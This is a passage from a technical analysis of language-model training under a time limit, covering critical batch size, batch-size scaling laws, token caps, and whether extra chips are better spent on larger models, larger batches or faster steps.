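The critical batch size changes during training, so a single value for a whole run is a kind of average. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly at different points. From saved checkpoints of the open OLMo models, they trained copies with different batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably harm the loss. The critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. The pattern was similar for models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. By starting with a small batch and enlarging it, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

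The similar results at the two model sizes support the view that N matters little. The levelling off is harder to reconcile with steady growth as D^0.47. The measurements differ in kind, because a branch tests whether a larger batch does harm over a short stretch, while the other two studies compare whole runs trained to a target loss. But if the plateau is real and lasts, extrapolating the data law to much longer runs would overestimate the batch sizes developers can use.

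Zhou and colleagues, who questioned whether smaller batches always save tokens, found no such plateau in their runs at a constant learning rate. Both the batch size that reached the target loss with the fewest tokens and the smallest batch size that could reach it at all kept growing as the loss fell. They point out that, for a model of fixed size, this growth can be described equally well in terms of loss or data, so their result doesn't show which of the two matters. The result does fit the regression argument, because if the learning rate stays constant while the best ratio of learning rate to batch size falls, the batch size has to rise.

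They also found that a run whose batch size rose from 2 million to 6 million tokens, increasing every 125 billion tokens, had a consistently lower training loss than one that stayed at 4 million. The model was a mixture of experts, so the benefit isn't confined to dense models.

### Optimizers and mixtures of experts

The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into an update, and a better one can make larger batches useful. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, made little difference at small batches and more at large ones. Changing it from 0.9 to 0.975 had almost no effect on the critical batch size. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, also had almost no effect. Earlier work they cite found that preconditioning, which rescales the gradient to suit the shape of the loss, can raise the critical batch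 size.

Muon is a newer optimizer of roughly this type. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) finds that, under a version of Muon, the best learning rate falls with the amount of data D as D^−0.32, the same exponent that other researchers had reported for AdamW. Because this result is about learning rates, it only hints that a better optimizer might raise the critical batch size by a constant factor without changing its growth exponent.

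Poor tuning can also make a run look more batch-limited than it is. At a batch of 8,064 sequences, far above the best size, Bergsma and colleagues lowered the loss of a 610-million-parameter model from 2.923 to 2.891 by adjusting the weight decay. Adjusting the learning rate did not help. But the model reached a loss of 2.563 at its best batch size, so tuning closed less than a tenth of the gap.

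An older case suggests that an optimizer made for large batches can't remove the limit. The developers of one such optimizer, LAMB, used it to train the language model BERT in 76 minutes instead of three days, but doubling the batch from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens gave no further speedup. Bergsma and colleagues calculate from the amount of training text that the critical batch size was about 12 million tokens, between those two sizes.

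Fewer measurements exist for mixtures of experts. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, caution that developers can use the critical size to judge when a larger batch still helps, but not to choose the learning rate for it. In their tuning runs, the common rule of raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size needed a small correction. Mixtures of experts might also tolerate larger batches than dense models, because each expert receives only part of the batch and so has a noisier gradient than a dense layer. In a layer with 128 experts where each token uses four, an average expert receives a thirty-second of the batch.

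Developers' choices of batch size are consistent with the data law. DeepSeek's larger recent model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, for which the small-run formula in *Power Lines* gives a critical batch size of about 170 million tokens. The largest batch in that run was 94 million tokens. For Arcee's 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 125 million, and the largest batch was 134 million. Both batches are far above the ceiling of 11.6 million in Kaplan's law. These choices aren't measurements of the critical batch size, but both teams are unlikely to have chosen batches about ten times too large.

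### What the growth does to the token cap

If the batch can grow with the data as B = c × D^δ, for some constant c, then D appears on both sides of the formula for the token cap:

D = (T / step time) × c × D^δ

Solving for D gives

D = (c × T / step time)^(1 / (1 − δ))

Doubling the number of steps doubles the token cap if the batch is fixed (δ = 0), but multiplies it by 3.7 if δ is 0.47. The extra steps let the run process more text, which makes a larger batch useful, which lets it process still more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute of the largest efficient run grows by a factor of nearly 14. Halving the training time cuts the token cap by 73%, compared with 50% for a fixed batch.

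The next table applies different batch laws to the earlier case of a three-month run on H100 nodes, with 100 layers, 63 million steps and 20 tokens per parameter. The inverse law starts here from the 1.3 million tokens that Zhang and colleagues measured for their largest model. Kaplan's law uses losses from the refitted Chinchilla law.

| Batch law | Batch at the limit | Token cap | Compute (FLOP) |
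|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batch | 4 million | 253 trillion | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| Kaplan's loss law | 11 million | 700 trillion | 1.5 × 10^29 |
| Inverse of reducible loss | 117 million | 7,400 trillion | 1.6 × 10^31 |
| Zhang and colleagues' data law | 1,900 million | 119,000 trillion | 4.3 × 10^33 |

The choice of batch law therefore moves the limit on efficient scaling from 2 × 10^28 to a few times 10^33 FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude. No other assumption in the calculation matters nearly as much. Even changing the exponent from 0.47 to 0.46 changes the higher limit by a factor of about two.

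The bottom row is too speculative to be a forecast. It extends a law fitted on at most 25 billion tokens to nearly five million times as many, and a plateau anywhere in between would lower the estimate. It also requires about six times as many tokens as the top of Epoch AI's range for the supply in 2030. If the data law holds even approximately, a developer with three months to train will run out of text or chips long before batch size limits the run.

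For a developer who reaches the cap, the choice of law matters much less. Suppose the developer quadruples the size of the model with 12.6 trillion parameters, which trains on 253 trillion tokens. If the critical batch size depends only on data, the cap stays at 253 trillion tokens. The slight dependence on model size in Zhang and colleagues' fixed-data test would raise the cap by about 25%, including the extra text that a larger batch lets the run process. The inverse law would raise it by about a third, and Kaplan's law by only a percent or two, because the loss is already close to the floor. Under any of these laws, the developer can use most of the additional chips only by splitting the larger model across them.

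## Does a larger model reach the same loss in less time?

A larger model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens, and so after fewer steps. Whether it also takes less time depends on how much longer each step takes and on whether training on fewer tokens requires a smaller batch.

### Fewer steps for more compute

Kaplan and colleagues described this trade in an appendix in 2020. They fitted the loss during training with one term for the parameters and one for the steps:

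loss = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

N_c and S_c are constants, and S counts steps at the critical batch size. In this fit, a compute-efficient run stops when its loss is about 10% above the loss the model would reach if it trained forever. That limit is lower for a larger model, so the larger model reaches the target loss earlier, while its loss is still falling quickly.

If a model is k times the compute-efficient size for the target loss, the formula gives

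steps / optimal steps = [1 + (0.76 / 0.077) × (1 − 1 / k^0.077)]^(−1 / 0.76)

For k = 2.2 this comes to 0.55. The run needs 45% fewer steps, but each step takes 2.2 times as much arithmetic, so total compute rises by 20%. In Kaplan's account, the critical batch size depends only on the loss. Both models reach the same loss, so the larger one can use the same batch size and also needs 45% fewer tokens.

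Enlarging a model saves both steps and compute until it reaches the compute-efficient size. Beyond that size, compute rises. Kaplan's team compared a compute-efficient run with what they considered common practice, training a smaller model until its loss was about 2% above its final value. The compute-efficient model had 2.7 times the parameters but needed about an eighth of the steps and 65% less compute. A developer who usually over-trains can therefore save a lot of time by using a larger model, without using more training compute.

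Kaplan and colleagues warn against trusting the formula for very large models, because it doesn't describe the start of training. According to their other fits, a compute-efficient run of about 10^20 FLOP takes some 10,800 steps at the critical batch size. By the formula, a model ten times the compute-efficient size would need about 3,100 steps, and an infinitely large one about 470. But in most of their runs, they spent the first 3,000 steps raising the learning rate to its full value, and they fitted the formula only to later steps, so it may not hold for runs this short.

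### The same trade under the Chinchilla law

Kaplan's team recommended models that now look too large, so their result needs checking against the later law. At the compute-optimal split, the parameter term is β/α times the token term. Enlarging the model by a factor of k divides the parameter term by k^α. If the loss is to stay the same, the token term can grow by the amount this frees up, and the run can use fewer tokens:

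tokens / optimal tokens = [1 + (β / α) × (1 − 1 / k^α)]^(−1 / β)

This is Kaplan's formula with different exponents. The table compares the two formulas, using the exponents refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues and assuming 20 tokens per parameter at the optimum.

| Size, relative to optimal | Steps, Kaplan | Compute, Kaplan | Tokens, refit | Compute, refit | Tokens per parameter, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
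| 2.2 | 55% | 1.20 | 54% | 1.19 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.61 | 40% | 1.59 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 28% | 2.84 | 29% | 2.87 | 0.6 |
| Infinite | 4% | infinite | 14% | infinite | 0 |

The two laws give different optimal sizes but nearly the same figures for the extra compute needed to exceed them. In both, the first 1% of extra parameters saves 1% of the tokens. How fast the savings then shrink depends on the sum of the two exponents, 0.84 for Kaplan and 0.71 for the refit. The constants a and d don't affect this result, so it avoids the uncertainty in d, the least certain number in the refit. The unrounded original exponents give a similar result: a model 2.2 times the optimal size needs 17% more compute.

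The two fits differ much only in the limit of an infinite model. In Kaplan's fit, the step term is about a tenth of the parameter term, so removing the parameter term lets the step term grow elevenfold at the same loss. In the refit, the parameter and token terms are nearly equal, so the token term can only about double.

According to the refit, a model with 2.2 billion parameters would reach the earlier 1-billion-parameter run's loss of 2.529 after about 22,000 steps instead of 40,400. With 22 chips instead of ten, each step would still take one second, so the run would last a little over six hours instead of eleven.

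The row for a model ten times the size is doubtful because its ratio of 0.6 tokens per parameter is not far above those of the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded. Some of those runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. If very large models behave like that, they would need far more tokens than the formula gives.

### A study that favours smaller models

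Bergsma and colleagues also compared models that reach the same loss, and found that larger-than-optimal models were never the best choice. Their result differs mainly because they define training time as total compute divided by batch size, which is proportional to N × S. Under this definition, a model twice as large takes twice as long per step, which they report matched their measured running times. They trained on Cerebras CS-3 machines, and a 610-million-parameter model took about six hours on one machine. Their definition suits data parallelism, where each copy of the model gets no extra hardware when the model grows.

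The study chose a target loss of 2.6 and used a loss law fitted to its own runs to find pairs of model size (N) and training tokens (D) that reach it. The pairs ranged from 150 million parameters with 600 tokens per parameter to 2.1 billion parameters with two tokens per parameter. For each pair, the study raised the batch size step by step, added the extra tokens that a larger batch requires, and calculated the training time and compute. It then kept the combinations that no other combination beat on both. These included compute-optimal and over-trained models but no larger-than-optimal models.

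The reason is visible in their formula for the largest batch that a compute budget C allows:

B = (C / C_min − 1) × B_crit

C_min is the compute that a given pair needs with small batches. A larger-than-optimal model has a higher C_min, which leaves less of the budget for larger batches. It also trains on fewer tokens, which lowers the critical batch size, B_crit.

The next table gives values relative to the compute-optimal model, calculated from their fitted exponents. Every model reaches the same loss and uses the same total compute, three times the compute-optimal minimum.

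| Model size | Largest affordable batch | Time if step time grows with N | Time if step time stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.77 |
| Optimal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four times | 0.32 | 3.17 | 0.79 |

With their definition of time, the half-size model is the fastest and the large one takes more than three times as long as the optimal one. The order is reversed in the last column, which assumes that enough chips share each copy of the model to keep the step time constant, so only the number of steps matters. Bergsma and colleagues also tried this assumption and found that large models trained on little text were then the fastest, though they used more compute. They note that no transformer can reach this extreme, because its layers have to run one after another.

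They also support this with real runs. With large batches, their models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter beat models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter on both time and compute. But they use the same definition of time for these runs. The smaller model has 32 layers and the larger one has ten, so if many chips had shared each layer, the larger model might well have taken less time per step.

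Their results also show that the final ratio of tokens to parameters can be a misleading sign of whether a run was compute-optimal. The 2.1-billion-parameter model needs two tokens per parameter with small batches. If its batch is so large that it uses ten times the minimum compute, it needs 20. A smaller model could have reached the same loss with less compute, even though 20 tokens per parameter looks compute-optimal.

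### The condition that reconciles them

Suppose the step time grows as N^p and the critical batch size as D^δ. If p is 0, a larger model takes no longer over each step; if p is 1, doubling the model doubles the step time. A developer who always trains at the same multiple of the critical batch size needs a number of steps proportional to D / D^δ, so

T ∝ N^p × D^(1 − δ)

At the compute-optimal size, 1% more parameters lets the run reach the same loss with 1% fewer tokens. Each step then takes p% longer, and the number of steps falls by (1 − δ)%. Going above the optimal size therefore shortens training only if

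p + δ < 1

In Kaplan's result, p and δ are both zero because the critical batch size does not change at a fixed loss. In Bergsma and colleagues' result, p = 1 and δ is about 0.46, so p + δ is well above one.

The condition applies to the first step above the optimal size. As the model grows further, each additional 1% of parameters saves less than 1% of the tokens, so unless p is zero, training time reaches a minimum and then rises. The table gives training time relative to that of the compute-optimal model, calculated with the refitted Chinchilla exponents. It uses δ = 0.47, the exponent Zhang and colleagues measured, and δ = 0 for a batch size that does not depend on the amount of text.

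| p | δ | p + δ | Time at 2.2 times the size | Time at 10 times the size | Fastest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.29 | no limit |
| 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.19 | 2.87 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.52 | no limit |
| 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1.59 | 5.16 | 0.5 |

With p = 1 and δ = 0, time is proportional to compute, so the compute-optimal model is the fastest. If the critical batch size grows with the data, the fastest model is about half the compute-optimal size, which agrees with Bergsma and colleagues' preference for over-trained models. Their conclusion therefore follows from how they measure time and doesn't apply to a developer who can split the model across more chips.

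The middle value of p represents a developer who adds chips as the model grows, but not enough to keep each step from taking longer. A model ten times larger then takes 1.9 times as long per step. If δ is 0.47, this developer's best choice is a model about three times the compute-optimal size, which saves only 11% of the time and uses 37% more compute.

For a run at the critical batch size, enlarging the batch would be a better use of that compute than enlarging the model. By McCandlish's relation, spending 37% more compute on a larger batch removes 21% of the steps. At four times the critical batch size, it removes only 6%, and the larger model becomes the better option. If p is zero, the larger model is already the better option at the critical batch size. A model 2.2 times the optimal size then saves 28% of the time for 19% more compute, while a larger batch would save 14% for the same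 compute.

### Spending the chips on faster steps

A developer can also use extra chips to shorten the training steps of the model they already have. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) estimates how much time this saves by simulating H100 chips, based partly on speeds that Nvidia has published. The simulation compares a setup that processes the most text per chip each second with one that makes each step as short as possible. Both use a batch of 1,024 sequences, or about 4 million tokens, so a run reaches the same loss after the same number of steps in either setup.

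| Parameters | Chips, efficient setup | Chips, fast setup | Step time, efficient | Step time, fast | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 1,024 | 0.60 s | 0.22 s | 2.7 |
| 8 billion | 512 | 2,048 | 1.00 s | 0.60 s | 1.7 |
| 32 billion | 2,048 | 8,192 | 1.95 s | 0.70 s | 2.8 |
| 70 billion | 4,096 | 32,768 | 2.10 s | 0.56 s | 3.75 |

For the smallest model, the fast setup gives each chip one sequence per step instead of eight. The 70-billion-parameter model already has one sequence per copy, so the fast setup splits each copy across 32 chips instead of four. This mostly saves time that chips spend waiting while the copies exchange gradients. By Min's formulas, that wait takes up about 1.4 seconds of the original 2.1-second step. It falls to about 0.1 seconds after the split because each chip exchanges gradients for an eighth as many parameters. Splitting each copy across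 64 chips instead of 32 makes the step slightly slower, at 0.59 seconds.

These are projections, and Min calls them illustrative. For the largest model, Min set the network speed to make the simulation reproduce a step of 2.1 seconds in the efficient setup. A faster network would shorten that step and leave less time for the extra chips to save. Still, the speedups are slightly below the 4 to 4.8 times that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule for falling utilization would give for eight times the chips.

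Eight times the chips could instead be used to train a model eight times larger than optimal. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the larger model needs 31% of the tokens. If the batch and the step time stay the same, it reaches the target loss 3.3 times as fast, or only 1.9 times as fast with p = 0.27. It would also have less than one token per parameter, where the law is unreliable. Faster steps save about as much time as the larger model does in the best case, and that saving doesn't depend on the loss law. The larger model takes about 2.5 times the compute of the optimal one, while the fast setups use 1.4 to 2.9 times as many chip-hours as the efficient ones.

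A line fitted through the four fastest step times in the simulation gives a rough value of 0.25 for p, close to the middle value in the earlier table. But step time grows unevenly. It almost triples between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, then hardly changes up to 70 billion. From 8 billion to 70 billion, the number of chips grows sixteenfold while the number of parameters grows about ninefold, and each chip does about 40% less arithmetic per second.

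A developer with spare chips should therefore use them to shorten each step first. Once adding chips no longer makes the steps faster, the developer can still use them to train a larger model. If step time barely rises with model size, as in the simulation between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, p + δ stays well below one.

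## How much capability is lost when extra compute goes into parameters?

Once a developer has made each training step as short as possible, the deadline limits how many tokens the run can process, so more chips allow a larger model but not more text. According to the refitted Chinchilla law, making a compute-optimal model ten times larger and training it on the same text improves it as much as 6.4 times the compute would if split optimally between parameters and text. Making it a hundred times larger is equivalent to only 19 times the compute, and the equivalent increase can never exceed about 56 times, however large the model.

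### Converting extra parameters into effective compute

At the compute-optimal split, α times the parameter term of the loss equals β times the token term. The parameter term is therefore β / (α + β) of the reducible loss, and the token term is the remaining α / (α + β). With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, these shares are 51% and 49%.

Enlarging N by a factor of k divides the parameter term by k^α and leaves the token term alone. The reducible loss falls to this fraction of its starting value:

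(α + β × k^−α) / (α + β)

Along the compute-optimal path, the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α + β)). Working backwards from the loss to the compute gives

effective-compute gain = [(α + β × k^−α) / (α + β)]^(−(α + β) / (αβ))

The table uses this formula with both sets of exponents. Because the text and the batch stay the same, actual compute also grows by a factor of k.

| Model size, k | Tokens per parameter | Gain, refit | Gain, unrounded original fit | Gain from the next 1% of compute, refit |
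|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.88% |
| 4 | 5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.77% |
| 10 | 2 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 0.63% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 19 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Infinite | 0 | 56 | 51 | 0 |

The first doubling of parameters wastes almost no compute. Near the optimum, a small shift from tokens to parameters barely changes the loss, so a developer who adds only parameters at first does nearly as well as one who adds both. The waste then grows slowly. At ten times the original model size, 1% more compute still increases effective compute by 0.63%.

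The earlier small run, with 1 billion parameters and 20.2 billion tokens, has a loss of 2.529, so it typically gives the right token a probability of 8.0%. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on the same text would reach a loss of 2.332, or a probability of 9.7%. A compute-optimal run with the same tenfold increase in compute would reach 2.289, or 10.1%. The larger model therefore gets 82% of the compute-optimal run's improvement in loss.

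These figures assume that the extra parameters make the layers wider, since adding layers would lengthen each step. They also assume that the law holds at low ratios of tokens to parameters, which only direct experiments can establish. The last two rows depend most on this second assumption.

### Why the gain has a ceiling

The token term stays fixed because the run trains on no additional text, so even an infinitely large model would keep 49% of the original reducible loss. A compute-optimal run would need about 56 times the original compute to reach the same loss, so adding parameters alone can never match a compute-optimal run larger than that.

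The two fits give nearly the same gains because the constants a and d cancel and only the exponents remain. The tenfold model's gain would be 6.6 if both refitted exponents were 0.02 lower (about one standard error) and 6.3 if they were 0.02 higher. The ceiling would change much more, to 72 and 45 respectively.

But the calculation starts from each fit's own optimum, and these optima differ. The earlier run at the token cap has 12.6 trillion parameters and 253 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Under the refit, this is close to compute-optimal. Under the original fit, a run with this much compute should have almost 150 tokens per parameter, so the model is already too large before the developer enlarges it.

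| Model size, relative to 12.6 trillion | Gain, refit | Gain, unrounded original fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 3.3 |

The original fit also lowers the ceiling for this run to about 11. The refit is the better guide, but this run is far outside the data used for either fit, in which the largest model had about 16 billion parameters.

Better training text, however, might let a developer enlarge the model further before reaching the same level of waste. Besiroglu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's finding that the optimal number of tokens per parameter is lower when the text is better.

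### If a lower loss allows a larger batch

So far the batch size has been fixed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph proposed that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss. If so, a larger model can use a larger batch and process more text in the same number of steps.

Suppose the developer enlarges a compute-optimal model tenfold and keeps the batch at its critical size. If the reducible loss falls to a fraction r of its old value, the batch grows by 1 / r, and so does the number of tokens. The extra tokens lower the loss further, which allows a slightly larger batch again. With the refit exponents, the process settles where

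r = 0.513 × 10^−α + 0.487 × r^β

The solution is r = 0.645, so the batch grows by 55%. The run uses 15.5 times the original compute, which increases effective compute by a factor of 11.7. Putting the same compute into parameters alone, with the old batch size, would increase it by a factor of 8.3. The ceiling also rises from 56 to about 580, because the token term can now shrink a little as the model grows.

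If Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice were right, a batch-limited developer would lose almost no capability. In their fits, the optimal number of training steps grows only as C^0.03, where C is compute. Ten times the compute would call for just 7% more steps, so keeping the number of steps fixed would hardly matter. They thought the true exponent might be zero.

Under the Chinchilla law, a compute-optimal run with ten times the compute needs 3.1 times the tokens. Under the inverse law, its batch size can grow by only about 1.5 times, so the number of steps would have to double, which the deadline doesn't allow.

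The first table applies if the critical batch size depends only on data. But Zhang's team found that it also rises with model size. Combined with their data law, this rise would let a tenfold larger model use a batch about 46% larger, close to the 55% from the inverse law. The run would then use 14.6 times the compute and gain a factor of 10.8, compared with 8.1 from parameters alone. The first table is still the safer basis for planning, because the rise is slight and was measured on small models.

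Under Kaplan's formula for the critical batch size, enlarging the model would raise the usable batch size more for small runs than for large ones. A tenfold larger version of the small run could use a batch about 67% larger, compared with about 2% for the 12.6-trillion-parameter run.

### Dividing the chips between batch and parameters

Increasing the batch beyond the critical size still brings some benefit, so a developer might use some of the extra chips for that. If the deadline fixes the number of steps S, and the developer has enough chips to keep the time per step constant, compute is proportional to N × B, where N is the number of parameters and B is the batch size.

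By the relation that McCandlish and colleagues found, a run with batch size B needs 1 + B / B_crit times the minimum number of tokens. Its B × S tokens therefore do only the work of

useful tokens = B × S / (1 + B / B_crit)

A batch 1% larger adds only 1 / (1 + B / B_crit) percent to the useful tokens. For the best split, the compute-optimal condition changes to

α × a / N^α = [β × d / (useful tokens)^β] / (1 + B / B_crit)

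The left side is the benefit of more parameters and the right side is the benefit of a larger batch. The divisor on the right is 1.25 at a quarter of the critical batch size, 2 at the critical size and 5 at four times the critical size. Adding parameters therefore becomes gradually more favorable as the batch grows, but the rule sets no maximum batch size.

If a developer trains at the critical size, already follows this rule and then gets ten times the compute, the best split is a model 4.8 times larger and a batch 2.1 times larger. This raises effective compute by a factor of 3.8. Spending all the extra compute on parameters would raise it by a factor of 3.3, and spending it all on the batch by a factor of 2.2.

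But that developer starts with a very large model. At the critical size, the rule gives 7.3 times as many parameters as the compute-optimal split would for the same useful tokens. Most developers would start closer to the compute-optimal split, with about 20 useful tokens per parameter. For them, the best use of ten times the compute is a model 9.0 times as large and a batch 1.1 times as large, which is almost the same as putting all the extra compute into parameters.

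Both cases assume a constant critical batch size. If it grows with the useful tokens as D^0.47, the useful tokens added by a larger batch raise the critical size, which offsets part of the efficiency loss, and the divisor becomes 1 + 0.53 × B / B_crit. The table compares the choices for ten times the compute, with each gain relative to the starting run's effective compute.

| Starting run, at the critical batch size | Critical size | Best growth of model and batch | Gain, best split | Gain, all parameters | Gain, all batch |
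|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | Constant | 9.0 and 1.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Compute-optimal | Grows with data | 6.4 and 1.6 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Already follows the rule | Constant | 4.8 and 2.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Already follows the rule | Grows with data | 4.0 and 2.5 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Putting all the extra compute into parameters works better than putting it all into a larger batch in every row. It also works nearly as well as the best split between the two, unless the model is already much larger than compute-optimal.

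The rule also applies to a developer with no extra chips. If the model is compute-optimal and the batch is at the critical size, the developer could double the model's size and halve the batch. The number of steps and the total compute would stay the same, but effective compute would rise by 20% if the critical size is constant, or by 9% if it grows with data. This gain is possible because steps are limited, and the ordinary compute-optimal split doesn't account for that limit.

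All of this assumes that an oversized batch harms a run exactly as a smaller supply of text would. Some runs by Bergsma and colleagues allow a rough check. They trained models with 610 million parameters on about 12 billion tokens, using a range of batch sizes. For that much text, their small-run formula gives a critical size of about 2,100 sequences. The useful-token formula, combined with the refitted Chinchilla law, then predicts how far the loss should rise above its value at the best batch size of 252 sequences:

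| Batch, in sequences | Predicted rise in loss | Measured rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4,032 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 8,064 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The close match is probably partly luck. Strictly, the critical batch size should depend on the useful tokens, which are far fewer than 12 billion in these runs. Recalculating it from the useful tokens roughly doubles the predicted rises, so the version of the rule with a growing critical size may overestimate the harm from very large batches.

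A developer can also improve compute efficiency by varying the batch size during the run. Li and colleagues derived the best schedule for a fixed number of steps and tokens. If the learning rate stays constant, the batch should start at half its average size and reach the average three-quarters of the way through the run. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, a constant batch size is best. They report that their schedules improve compute efficiency by 6% to 15%. This gain is useful but small compared with the differences in the table, and a growing batch needs extra chips or longer steps towards the end of the run.

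### Does the three-term law imply the same split?

Schaipp proposed a loss law in July 2026 that addresses this choice more directly, because it gives the batch and the number of steps separate terms:

loss = floor + a / N^α + e / B^ε + g / S^γ

Here e, ε, g and γ are new constants, and a and α take different values from those in the Chinchilla law. If a developer divides a fixed number of tokens optimally between B and S, the last two terms merge into a single power of D, and the law has the Chinchilla form again.

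Schaipp fitted the law to two collections of training runs with models of up to about a billion parameters. The larger collection is public and has roughly 3,000 runs. Choosing the best learning rate for each combination of model size, batch size and amount of text left him with 246 results for fitting and 54 for testing. The fitted law predicts the best batch size for a given number of tokens (D) well, which is the task he mainly designed it for. It finds that the best batch size grows as D^0.566, compared with D^0.571 in the original analysis of the same runs. This result can be found using only two batch sizes for each combination of model size and amount of text, which cuts the number of runs to 28%.

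With the number of steps fixed, the last term is constant. The developer only has to balance the first two, and the best split satisfies

α × a / N^α = ε × e / B^ε

This condition has the same form as the Chinchilla condition, but with batch size in place of tokens and no divisor that grows with the batch. The best model size therefore grows as C^(ε/(α + ε)), and the best way to split a tenfold increase in compute between parameters and batch size is the same each time. The next table compares the laws for a developer who starts with the best split for the number of steps and then gets ten times the compute.

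| Law | Growth of model | Growth of batch |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla with a constant critical size | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Chinchilla with a critical size that grows with data | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Three-term law, public runs | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Three-term law, OpenEuroLLM runs | 1.6 | 6.4 |

So the three-term law doesn't imply the same split, and its two fits give different splits. On the public runs, it implies enlarging the model and the batch about equally. The useful-token rule gives the same result when the batch is far below the critical size, where the divisor is close to one.

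The similarity may arise because many of the runs were probably below their critical batch size, where a power law in the batch can look adequate. Their largest batch was 4.2 million tokens, and the small-run formula in *Power Lines* gives a critical size of about 5.5 million for a run on 20 billion tokens. The power law would then not capture the saturation that matters to a batch-limited developer. In the fit to the public runs, making the batch ten times larger removes 27% of the batch term, however large the batch already is.

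The formula that Li and colleagues derived from optimization theory behaves differently. It includes a loss term from gradient noise, which falls in inverse proportion to batch size, and a term that no batch size can reduce. The two are equal at the critical batch size, so a batch ten times larger than that removes 90% of the noise term, and further increases reduce the loss only slightly. The theory strictly covers only convex losses and plain gradient descent, but the formula closely matched the loss curves of a language model after the early part of training.

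Schaipp also warns against using the three-term law to divide compute between parameters and tokens. When he merged the batch and step terms for the public runs, the loss fell with tokens as D^−0.079, whereas a Chinchilla law fitted directly to the same collection gave D^−0.336. His fit also puts the lowest achievable loss at almost zero, although text can't be predicted perfectly. The effect of model size, which a batch-limited developer needs to know, seems to be the least reliable part of the law.

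For the small run, the recommended way to split extra compute between model size and batch size depends on which fit is used. The fit to the public runs predicts a loss of 2.226. With ten times the compute, it predicts 1.994 with the best split, 2.010 with only a larger batch and 2.012 with only a larger model, so the choice makes little difference. The OpenEuroLLM fit recommends a model 6.7 times larger and a batch only 1.5 times larger, because by that fit the run starts with too few parameters.

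The law is more useful for judging whether larger models can use larger batches. Schaipp used it to calculate how the steps needed to reach a target loss vary with batch size, and the curve hardly changed when he enlarged the model at a fixed number of tokens. This agrees with Zhang's experiments, but it is weak support because the law assumes that the batch and step terms are the same for every model size. When he fitted each size separately, the exponent for the best batch fell from about 0.76 for the smallest model to 0.50 for the largest.

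### From loss to performance on tasks

A difference in loss is easier to judge when expressed as effective compute, which can be converted into time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used an estimate that the compute of the largest training runs grows 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes a little over 19 months. If it goes entirely into parameters, it is equivalent to a 6.4-fold increase split optimally, which takes about 15 and a half months. A developer who can only add parameters therefore falls almost four months behind one who could split the tenfold increase optimally. With a hundredfold increase, the delay is about 14 months.

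Raw differences in loss are harder to interpret, especially for very large models. By the refit, quadrupling the size of the 12.6-trillion-parameter model would lower its loss from 1.842 to 1.837, and the loss of the compute-optimal run with the same compute would be 0.0003 lower still. The 0.005 reduction corresponds to 3.7 times the effective compute. Both differences look negligible because the floor makes up almost all of the loss. The standard error on the floor is 0.03, six times the 0.005 reduction.

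Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, depended almost entirely on its loss on the training distribution, whether or not the model was close to the end of its training. They compared fully trained models of different sizes with one large model at different stages of its training. The result is encouraging for larger-than-optimal models, which also stop before they are fully trained. Because these models have seen little text, they might otherwise be expected to do worse outside their training data than their loss suggests. But the models in the comparison had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they were tested on predicting text, not on solving problems.

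The same improvement in loss can raise scores on some tasks much more than on others. Li and colleagues found that models trained with their batch schedule had lower losses than models trained with a constant batch and the same compute. The schedule raised the dense model's score from 32.2% to 35.4% on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, but only from 56.2% to 56.4% on an easy set of school science questions. A mixture-of-experts model improved on most tests but fell from 32.6% to 32.3% on a harder set of science questions. Kaplan and colleagues warned that abilities can change abruptly even when loss falls smoothly. A developer who trains a larger-than-optimal model can use the loss to estimate how much compute the imbalance wastes, but has to test the model to learn which abilities it affects.

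## Does it matter whether the model grows in width, depth or number of experts?

The gains in the last section are based on the assumption that the extra parameters make each layer wider, which lets more chips share the work so that the step takes no longer. A developer could add layers instead, but layers run one after another, so doubling their number halves the token cap. Adding experts increases the number of parameters without increasing the arithmetic for each token, so it can lower the loss but doesn't put idle chips to use.

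### If depth grows with size

Developers have usually made larger models both wider and deeper. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a curve to the models that DeepMind trained for the Chinchilla paper:

layers = 3.67 × (N / 1 million)^0.27

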